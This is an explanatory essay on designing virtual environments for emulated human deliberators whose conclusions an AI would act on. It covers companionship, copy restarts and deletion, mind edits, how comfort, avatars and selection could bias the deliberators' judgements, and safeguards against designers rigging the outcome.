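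In *Imagining yourself as a digital person (two sketches)*, Karnofsky invents a woman who has just become an emulation and describes waking up on a mountainside. When a friend calls the mountainside fake, she says it is like others she has been to. Many emulations might come to feel the same way, but nobody can check yet.

### A town in place of a crew

A quarrel that could spoil a year for a crew of six would hardly matter in a town of a thousand, where a resident could meet someone new every week for 19 years. Christiano expected his deliberator to build a community. Karnofsky imagines emulations moving house, finding jobs and dating much as people do now.

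A large population isn't necessarily varied. In Horgan's *When Simulations Replace Reality*, an interview in *Scientific American*, Hanson predicts that most ems will be copies of a few hundred highly productive people. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) of *The Age of Em* illustrates this with a bar where the barman and all the customers are copies of Elon Musk, so the barman already knows what everyone wants to drink. A town of a thousand made from ten people would have a hundred versions of each, with different recent memories but much the same temperament and sense of humour.

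Scanning a thousand different people would solve this problem, but each would have a family outside and a life of their own. Residents who were there mainly to keep the deliberators company would need something worth doing for themselves.

A larger crew may not be enough to keep people well. McMurdo's larger winter crew reported more distress than the South Pole's, though differences in how the crews were selected may explain that.

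### Companions on demand

A designer could also supply made-to-order companions. Hanson, quoted in Slate Star Codex, expects ems (brain emulations) to have access to an "open source lover", a freely available partner. He thinks an ordinary relationship between equals should be worth at least about half as much per minute as one with the best such lover. The factor is presumably two because someone who runs a lover pays for two emulations instead of one.

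If the virtual lover were a full emulation, relieving one person's loneliness would mean confining another person. The Cold Takes essay warns that anyone with a server could abuse a copy whose code was public.

A companion without a mind would avoid that problem, but it might be less comforting if the deliberator knew that it had no mind. If the deliberator did not know, the designer would be deceiving it about its friends. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) lists systematic deception among the wrongs that people could do to emulations, along with wrongful destruction and inflicting suffering.

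The designer might not know which kind of companion it was. A program that could be good company for fifty years might need memories, moods and preferences of its own. *Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) proposes judging the treatment of virtual animals by analogy with real ones. As BioEdge explains, this means assuming that an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original. A companion written from scratch has no original, so the rule can't be applied to it. Simple characters who sold bread or drove buses would raise few of these difficulties, and real people would still be better as friends.

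### Leaving, pausing and slowing down

Unlike an Antarctic winterer, a deliberator could stop at any time if it had somewhere to go. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* describes two possibilities from Hanson's book. An em could retire and run very slowly, which would need little computing power, or store itself and wake occasionally to see what had changed.

A fast deliberator could slow to normal speed and talk to its family again, much as a crew member could by going home. In a talk reported by Gizmodo, Sandberg asked whether emulations should have a right to live in real time so that they could interact properly with the rest of society. Such a right would let every deliberator end its isolation. It would also require few resources, since a slower emulation needs less computing power at any moment.

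Pausing an emulated deliberator would not rest it, because it would experience nothing while paused and resume exactly as tired, bored or angry as before. A pause could spare it a long wait for a letter from home, but if its colleagues carried on for a subjective year in the meantime, it would come back a year behind them.

Saved states could make the freedom to leave worthless. If a deliberator asked to leave on day 900, the operators could let it go and then restart the copy saved on day 899, before it had asked. They could do this every time and truthfully say that they had never refused a request. The Cold Takes essay describes a political version of the problem, in which a ruler designs an environment that resets itself whenever someone is about to remove the ruler from power. To protect the freedom to leave, a request would have to cover the deliberator's saved states too, and someone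 independent would have to check that the operators complied.

### A rested mind every morning

Fatigue and boredom affect how well people work. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, suggested saving an emulation's state regularly and identifying the moment when it worked best. Operators could start a fresh copy from that saved state for each short task and delete the copy afterwards. Slate Star Codex describes a version in which an emulation takes one holiday, and every working day begins with a new copy of it as it was on its return.

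Shulman thought the method could multiply productivity severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. Most of that gain would probably come from eliminating sleep and free time. Hanson estimates that mental fatigue reduces performance by about 0.1 per cent a minute and that rest restores it at 1 per cent a minute. After an hour's work, a person would be about 6 per cent below their best and need a six-minute break. Removing this fatigue would add little more than a tenth to a day's output, whereas having fresh copies work 24 hours a day instead of eight would triple it.

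A deliberator with no deadline and unlimited computing power, as in Christiano's scheme, might benefit from never having to make an important judgement while exhausted, though it would not need to triple its output.

Restarting could also counteract ageing. Hanson expects emulations that run faster to age mentally faster in outside time, so a 40-year-old who deliberated for a subjective century would have 140 years of experience. Nobody knows how well a mind that old would work. Hanson expects most working emulations to be near their most productive age. He cites research that puts novelists' best work at 38 to 50 if they work experimentally, and at 29 to 40 if they start from a clear concept.

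A restarted deliberator forgets what it has learned, so a copy without yesterday's memories would have to read about yesterday's argument. If each day added ten minutes of notes, reading them would fill an eight-hour day after 48 days. Summaries would help, but they might omit whatever had made an argument convincing. Shulman proposes saving a new state after the emulation has learned what a task requires. In a deliberation, learning is much of the task, so the operators would have to save a new state almost every day. Restarts would then erase only short periods, such as a bad afternoon, and the deliberator would otherwise live a fairly ordinary life.

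Occasional restarts might be more useful. After finishing a difficult argument, a deliberator could ask a rested copy of itself from the previous month to check it. The copy would know nearly as much but would not yet be attached to the conclusion.

### Is ending a copy a death?

Hanson says that deleting a copy made a few hours ago could usually count as "a rather small loss". Sandberg takes a similar view in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*. He says an emulation that is destroyed and restored from a backup has a partial death, losing only its memories since the backup. On both accounts, the loss should grow with the time since the copy or backup was made. Deleting an hour might be like forgetting the end of a party, but deleting ten years would destroy friendships and ideas that existed nowhere else.

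Philosophers disagree about less extreme cases. Shulman cites a 2009 survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought the person dies. Shulman notes that the question is about a person's successors. A copy that is about to end may have no successor, only a sibling copy that doesn't remember the day the ending copy had.

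Karnofsky's second sketch presents the problem from the copy's point of view. Someone orders a temporary copy to help meet a deadline at work, goes to sleep, and wakes up in a hotel room as the copy. "I didn't want to BE the copy!" it protests. The original eventually lets it choose between working for the day and then ending, working and then retiring to a slower community, or staying on as a sort of identical twin. Karnofsky wants to make temporary copies easier to imagine, and he thinks some people would agree to end. But the sketch also raises a problem with consent, because people may agree to a copy's death while imagining that they will be the one who survives.

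Retirement would avoid the deaths, but it could take a great deal of computing. A deliberator that restarted every day for a hundred subjective years would leave behind about 36,500 copies. If each retired and lived for another fifty years, and computing rose in proportion to subjective time, the retired copies would need about 18,000 times as much computing as the deliberation itself. They would also all want to call the same family. A designer who counted ending a copy as a death would therefore have a strong reason to restart deliberators rarely.

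### Auditioning a group

Copying emulations would let a designer try out many groups before choosing one, which space agencies can rarely do. The Cold Takes essay suggests that emulations could copy themselves to find out what several years of meditation would do, or what life is like in another city. Since the copies would start out identical, such experiments could be smaller and more conclusive than today's. Shulman suggests testing copies exhaustively for their loyalties and dispositions. Both proposals concern individuals, but operators could test groups in the same way.

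One trial per group would not be enough, because a chance remark could make the same people friends in one trial and enemies in another. If luck accounted for half the variance in groups' scores, the winning group would, on average, keep only half its lead over an ordinary group in a second trial. Short trials would also miss problems that take decades to develop, and trials lasting decades would amount to holding the deliberation many times over.

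The people in the trials could suffer, too. Testing a thousand groups of six to find one that got on well would involve 6,000 people. If 5 per cent developed a mental disorder, as in an Antarctic winter, 300 people would become ill. Sandberg told Live Science that it is an open question whether an emulation may volunteer for a very painful experiment knowing that a backup will replace it. Current views on self-experimentation would forbid this.

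Bradley and Saad describe a fictional emulation called Emma, whose makers reach a working human mind by trial and error. Before she can think coherently, she goes through the equivalent of millions of years of disordered processing, some of it resembling dreams or psychosis. Bradley and Saad argue for a strong presumption against creating such beings and aligning them with human goals until people have resolved the ethical problems. Trial groups would start with working minds, but the objection to causing suffering to get a better product applies to them too.

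Far smaller trials could provide much of the benefit. If groups' true qualities followed a normal distribution and the trials measured them accurately, the best of 12 groups would be about 1.6 standard deviations above average, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. A designer could therefore get half the improvement with 72 people instead of 6,000. The designer could also feasibly let any of the 72 stop their trial and give all of them somewhere to live afterwards.

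### Changing the mind instead

A designer could leave the virtual environment plain and instead alter the deliberator so that it never became tired or bored. Shulman suggests that software could imitate the effects of drugs, neurosurgery or genetic changes. He expects most such experiments to leave emulations impaired or mentally ill, and thinks the research would be feasible only if experimenters could delete the damaged emulations.

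Karnofsky thinks an emulation's body would be much easier to change than its personality, because people might be able to run a brain without understanding how to alter it. Hanson told Horgan that emulations would inherit their desires from the "spaghetti code" that evolution gave humans. Programmers use this term for code so tangled that changing one part tends to disrupt others.

Boredom is unpleasant, but it also leads people to abandon unproductive work, so it may be part of thinking well. A deliberator that could not be bored might spend decades refining a distinction that the person it was copied from would have dropped in a week.

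Changes to the virtual world are also easier to reverse than changes to a brain. If a new landscape disappoints everyone, the designer can restore the old one, and the residents will remember what they learned. Reversing a change to a brain might require restoring an earlier saved state, which would erase everything the deliberator had thought since. The deliberator might also be a poor judge of whether to go back, because an edit that made it content could also make it approve of the change.

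Mild edits that imitate familiar things would be easier to defend. Crews drink coffee and sometimes take sleeping pills, and a deliberator could have simulated equivalents that wore off within hours. But a deliberator that found its boredom unbearable might reasonably ask for something stronger, and refusing would mean letting it suffer to preserve a judgement that other people wanted. It could try the stronger edit for a subjective week while colleagues who knew it well watched for changes. If it then went back to its earlier state, it would lose only that week of memories.

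## Could a comfortable environment sway the deliberators' conclusions?

Countermeasures work by changing people's state of mind or by stopping it from getting worse, and state of mind can affect judgement. Whoever chooses the countermeasures may therefore influence the deliberators' conclusions without intending to. If better food and a pleasant view made a spacecraft engineer kinder towards animals, the spacecraft would fly just as well. A similar change in a simulated deliberator would matter far more, because an AI would act on the deliberator's opinions.

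This concern is weakest for countermeasures that keep people in their usual state. Someone who sleeps well in a quiet private room considers the question in roughly the same state as they would at home. Additions such as a spectacular view, an improved body or constant good cheer are more worrying. How much they matter depends on how easily virtual surroundings change people's opinions, which researchers have mostly studied in short sessions.

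### Twenty-five minutes above the Earth

Some astronauts say that seeing Earth from space changed their outlook, a change that the writer Frank White named the overview effect. McKeever, Nezami and Kourtis (2024), in *The overview effect and nature-relatedness*, tested a simulated version on 60 students. Half watched a 25-minute film of Earth in a headset, and the other half a guided meditation of the same length. They completed a 21-item questionnaire about their connection to nature before and after. One item stated that some species "are just meant to die out or become extinct", the kind of claim deliberators might have to judge.

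Connection to nature rose significantly after the film of Earth (P = 0.002) but not after the meditation (P = 0.65). The difference between the groups was also significant (P = 0.021) and accounted for about 9 per cent of the variation in how much scores changed. This means the groups' average changes differed by about 0.6 standard deviations, which is a lot for less than half an hour.

The view itself may not have caused the difference. The film had a voice-over about belonging, gratitude and "cosmic consciousness", while the meditation did not mention nature. The students also knew that the experiment was measuring their connection to nature, so those who had just heard the voice-over could probably guess which answers the researchers hoped for. All the students completed the second questionnaire immediately afterwards, so the change may have faded by the evening. The experiment is fair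 evidence that a persuasive film can briefly shift the values people report, but weak evidence that a window overlooking Earth would do the same.

Attempts to change how people regard one another have had less consistent results. After people cooperated with a Black avatar (a virtual body that represents someone) in one experiment, their explicit prejudice did not fall and their implicit bias fell only marginally. *Five canonical findings from 30 years of psychological experimentation in virtual reality* (Bailenson, DeVeaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that taking another person's perspective in virtual reality can promote empathy, but the effect depends on context and there is little long-term evidence.

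### The body as an influence

A designer could give a deliberator a taller or fitter body than the original person had. People tend to behave in ways that match their avatars, which psychologists call the Proteus effect. In one of the first experiments, people with taller avatars negotiated more confidently than those with shorter ones.

A meta-analysis of 46 experiments found that avatars had average effects of 0.22 to 0.26 on people's behaviour or attitudes. If these are correlations, the avatar accounted for about 5 to 7 per cent of the variation. Bailenson and colleagues add that the effect is stronger in headsets than on flat screens. It might be stronger still for an emulation, which would have no other body to return to.

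Some findings about the effect have not been replicated. Earlier studies found that an athletic avatar lowers heart rate and makes exercise feel easier, but Kocur, Mayer and colleagues found neither effect in 32 people on exercise bikes (*The Absence of Athletic Avatars' Effects on Physiological and Perceptual Responses*). In a later experiment, Kocur, Kloss and colleagues (2025) found that athletic avatars lowered people's heart rate while they held weights, but only if they had customised the avatars themselves (*Investigating the Impact of Customized Avatars and the Proteus Effect*). Letting deliberators design their own avatars might therefore strengthen the avatars' influence on them.

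Playing a part in a virtual world may have less effect than inhabiting a different body. Peña and colleagues asked people to act like extraverts in empty or crowded virtual rooms. According to PsyPost's *The identity shift effect may not extend to virtual reality environments*, the participants did not see themselves as more extraverted afterwards.

Some effects of a virtual body would be hard to foresee. Pia (2026), in *It is a matter of size*, reports that people with a larger virtual body learned better from rewards and had more favourable implicit attitudes towards high-calorie food. Implicit bias about weight fell whatever the size of the body. A designer who tested only the larger body might wrongly conclude that its size had reduced the bias.

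None of these experiments involved moral reasoning over years, and Jacquemin, Gräf and Shayan (2025), in *The Proteus Effect*, call for research on the long-term effects of having an avatar. Until that research is done, it would be prudent to give each deliberator a body much like the original person's.

### Good moods and weak arguments

In a 1990 experiment by Herbert Bless and colleagues, students recalled a happy or sad event and then heard either strong or weak arguments for raising student fees. The strong arguments persuaded sad students more than the weak ones did. Happy students found both about equally persuasive unless they had been told to pay attention to the content. This suggests that contented deliberators might accept poor arguments, but that a simple instruction to pay attention could help. They would already have good reason to do so, since their job would be to assess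 arguments.

Contentment might also influence which subjects people are willing to think about. Duane Wegener and colleagues found in 1995 that happy people examined a message more carefully when they expected it to be uplifting than when they expected it to be depressing. So happy deliberators might reason well about how good the future could be but neglect the suffering it might contain.

Mood can affect moral judgements too. In 2006, Piercarlo Valdesolo and David DeSteno reported that people who had just watched a comedy clip were more willing to approve of pushing a man off a footbridge to save five others. Nina Strohminger and colleagues later found that amusement had this effect, but the uplift people feel after hearing stories of great kindness had the opposite effect. A questionnaire might record both feelings as positive affect, so a designer could not tell from a high score which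 way the deliberators' judgements had moved.

These experiments were small, and similar findings have weakened when re-examined. In 2015, Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin combined experiments on whether feeling disgusted makes people judge wrongdoing more harshly. The average effect was about a tenth of a standard deviation, and it disappeared when they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results.

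Even a small effect could matter if it always pushed in the same direction. Suppose each judgement has a random error of one standard deviation, and a pleasant environment shifts every judgement by 0.1 standard deviations. Averaged over 400 judgements, the random error shrinks to 0.05, but the shift is still 0.1. The effects of ordinary moods may largely cancel out because moods come and go, but a permanent environment affects everyone in it every day. The deliberators might still notice the bias and correct for it.

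### Status and the choice of arguments

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, argues that morality is largely a status game in which people adopt moral positions partly to gain the respect of those around them. He adds that people ignore the influence of status because talking about it tends to lower their own. Critics object that writers who invoke status rarely define it and can use it to explain almost anything.

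The criticism is fair, but a designer can see the risk without a complete theory of status. Although recognition may help keep deliberators motivated, they will learn which conclusions make them popular if colleagues reserve their warmest praise for one kind. Praising someone for finding a mistake, whoever made it, would be safer than praising them for reaching the right view.

Dai also notes that philosophers who have read the same literature can reach very different conclusions, and that deciding which lines of argument to pursue takes judgement. Surroundings could therefore influence a group's conclusions by affecting which arguments it pursues, even if nobody accepted a bad one. For example, a group in a beautiful valley might spend twenty years on the value of landscapes and never consider the welfare of insects.

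### What ideal conditions might do to people

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, warned that people in a supposedly ideal environment might become "very twisted" in ways nobody can yet predict. For example, social pressure could go wrong, or people could choose a future that looked wonderful on inspection but was terrible. He concluded that such a deliberation can't serve as the definition of human values, because we already know ways it could fail.

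Another participant in the discussion replied that the deliberators could think of these dangers too, and could isolate part of the process and examine it from outside. Armstrong answered that they might notice a problem only after they had changed. He thought that including many different people would help, but that a larger group would create more opportunities for harmful social dynamics.

A similar disagreement appears in *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong*, a forum discussion of a rival proposal. The project's creator objects that emulating whole people, as Christiano suggested, would copy their biases along with their reasoning. The emulations might stagnate, go subtly mad, or gradually become people whose values no longer reflected the originals'. The rival proposal would instead have an AI work out the standards a person's brain uses to reason about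 values, and follow only the correct reasoning from them.

This would avoid the need for a virtual environment, but it may not entirely remove the influence of surroundings. A commenter imagines a new superintelligence that might conclude humans value pleasant brain states if the first human it met were wired up to feel constant pleasure. If it first met humans in their ancestral environment, it might conclude that they value nutritious food and healthy babies, although the brains would be basically the same.

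### Which ideal version of a person?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* (2021) examines the view that what is valuable for a person is whatever an idealised version of that person would value, perhaps after learning all the facts and reflecting at length. On this view, the idealised version's attitudes make things valuable, so there is no independent truth to check them against. What is valuable for the person then depends on which way of idealising people is right.

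Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or direct logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who learned that it would convert her too might regard reading it as brainwashing. If she read it, she would regard her conversion as an insight, but only because the novel had already changed her. The order of experiences could matter as well, since two copies of a person might end up with different values after reading the same books in different orders.

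In another of his examples, which is closer to a comfortable virtual environment, people enter machines that induce bliss and come to see time in them as the highest good. Similarly, deliberators who had lived happily in a simulated valley for fifty years might conclude that everyone should move to one. They could be right, since they would know far more about such a life than anyone outside, but they might simply have become attached to their home.

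Carlsmith considers several ways to choose a procedure, and all have problems. If designers choose it without consulting the person, they are likely to build in their own values. If the choice is based on the person's present attitudes, those attitudes may conflict or be mistaken. If it is based on the idealised person's attitudes, the reasoning is circular, and even brainwashing could pass by producing someone who approved of it. Deliberators' approval of their environment is therefore weak evidence that it has not distorted their judgement.

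He does not conclude that reflection is useless. Different procedures might converge on the same values, or at least on the view that some things, such as torturing cats, would be a mistake. But he thinks people must ultimately choose how far to defer to any idealised version of themselves.

### Misery distorts judgement too

Removing comforts to avoid swaying the deliberators could itself affect their conclusions. In bare rooms with no entertainment, they might become bored or resentful and answer carelessly or out of spite. Discomfort could also affect particular opinions. For example, people may overrate company after ten years of loneliness, or underrate it if they have never been lonely.

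Ordinary life is not a neutral standard either, because people form their values in particular towns, jobs and families, and would have formed different ones elsewhere. Carlsmith asks why judgements made in a "cool hour" should count for more than those made in a heated one, and doubts that the facts alone can answer the question.

Some environments are better for judgement than others, even if none is neutral. Almost everyone would trust a rested person's judgement over that of someone who had not slept for three days, and would discount opinions formed under threat. A sensible designer could aim for conditions that people with very different values would accept beforehand as fit for careful thought. These would probably include health, sleep, privacy, honest information and friends who sometimes disagree, but not permanent bliss.

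### Choosing people and choosing opinions

The choice of deliberators could influence their conclusions before anyone enters the virtual environment. Space agencies look for people who are calm and easy to live with. If such people tend to hold particular moral views, choosing them also selects for those views, even if nobody asks applicants about morality.

The size of this effect is easy to estimate. Suppose applicants are evenly divided on a moral question, and a designer accepts the 10% who score highest on some trait. The table shows how many of those accepted would hold the view correlated with that trait, assuming both follow a bell curve.

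| Correlation between trait and opinion | Share of applicants with the view | Share of those accepted with the view |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 50% | 57% |
| 0.14 | 50% | 60% |
| 0.38 | 50% | 76% |

The two larger correlations come from research on how openness to experience (a personality trait) relates to feeling connected to nature. Earlier research found a correlation of 0.38, while McKeever and colleagues found a non-significant 0.14 among their 60 students. With a correlation of 0.38, an evenly divided population would produce a group with a three-to-one majority.

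Which opinions a personality filter favours may depend on how the designer measures the trait. Jacob Hirsh and colleagues reported in 2010 that compassion was associated with liberal views and politeness with conservative ones, although both are aspects of agreeableness. Two reasonable-looking tests of agreeableness could therefore favour different opinions. Selecting for emotional stability might also remove the people who worry most about unlikely disasters, and some of those worries may be justified.

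Very agreeable people might also be reluctant to object when a colleague makes a bad argument. Their unanimity would then be weaker evidence than unanimity among people who enjoy arguing.

A designer could reduce these effects by excluding only people who would be in serious danger or would endanger others, and choosing by lottery from the rest. This group would probably quarrel more, so it would need better mediation and more space. If a trait is essential, the designer could at least compare the opinions of accepted and rejected applicants and report the difference along with the group's answer.

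### Letting deliberators inspect their surroundings

Deliberators who could see and change how their world worked would have some protection against hidden influence. A public record could list every change to the weather, the music or the deliberators' bodies, along with who made it and why. Anyone who suspected that a setting was affecting their judgement could switch it off and reconsider.

Carlsmith discusses the idea that persuasion may be illegitimate if it would have worked whatever its content. Deliberators could test for this. If a case for some conclusion seemed compelling over dinner in the valley, a colleague could argue the opposite case just as skilfully over another dinner. If that also seemed compelling, the dinner might be part of the reason. The test can't be decisive, because people also become attached to whichever family or town they grow up in, and few would call all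 such attachments illegitimate.

Letting a group shape its virtual world may also affect its opinions. In a follow-up to the experiment on prejudice, people who felt more strongly that the virtual space belonged to their group had more favourable explicit attitudes towards people of African descent. The feeling of ownership may not have caused those attitudes, but designers shouldn't assume that giving a group this control has no effect.

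Inspection would also work poorly if the environment had already changed what people looked for. It would help if someone who had not lived there, such as a newcomer or a copy from an early saved state, checked important conclusions.

### Comparing two environments

Operators could look for an environment's influence by running groups in different surroundings. Suppose they randomly assign ten groups of six people to a sunny valley and ten to a plain college in a rainy city, both comfortable. After the same number of subjective years, each group votes on whether creating more happy people matters as much as helping those who already exist. Eight of the valley groups vote yes, compared with four of the college groups.

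If the surroundings made no difference, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance about 17 per cent of the time. The operators have to count groups instead of people, because members of a group persuade one another. The next table shows how many groups they would need for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 per cent threshold.

| True share voting yes, valley and college | Groups needed in each place | People in total |
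|---|---|---|
| 80% and 40% | 23 | 276 |
| 70% and 50% | 93 | 1,116 |
| 60% and 50% | 388 | 4,656 |

Detecting anything but a strong influence would take thousands of people, all of whom could suffer in the process. Sending copies of the same group to both environments would remove differences in who took part. But identical copies could still reach different conclusions by chance, so the operators would also need to run some copies in the same environment to find out how often that happened.

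If all 20 groups voted yes, the result would still be compatible with about 14 per cent of similar groups voting no, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Unanimity also would not show that the environment had no influence, because everyone in both places lives comfortably in a simulation, has passed the same screening and knows that an AI may act on the vote. If every group concluded that simulated lives are as good as biological ones, adding a third simulated town would not show whether living in a simulation had persuaded them.

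It would be more useful to vary the features most likely to matter. For instance, some groups could have a culture that rewards dissent, and others a culture that values consensus. The operators could also present the groups' arguments to biological people who have never lived in a simulation, although those people would have much less time to consider them.

Disagreement between the groups would be informative too, but it wouldn't show which group had gone wrong. If there is no independent moral truth, perhaps neither had. To be cautious, an AI could act only on what the groups agreed about and leave the rest open. In Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, a 2026 interview, Dai and Fin Moorhouse discuss whether a good future requires philosophical agreement or well-designed institutions would be enough.

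### Keeping designers from choosing the answer

A designer who wanted a particular conclusion could secretly try several environments and present a deliberation that reached it as the only one, without bribing or threatening anyone. If each environment had a 20 per cent chance of leading to that conclusion, trying ten would give the designer an 89 per cent chance of getting it at least once.

To prevent this, operators could publish the starting environment, the question and the rules for changing either before the deliberation begins, then report every run, including any they abandoned. One organisation could choose the deliberators, another build the environment, and a third control the hardware. Anyone with money at stake, such as a company selling virtual homes, should have no part in the design.

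Financial interests are the easiest to exclude, but everyone has some stake in what humanity should value. A sincere designer might think it obvious that a good environment should, or shouldn't, include a church. Two designers with opposing views could each build an environment and inspect the other's for features that seemed likely to favour one side, though they would probably miss any assumption they shared.
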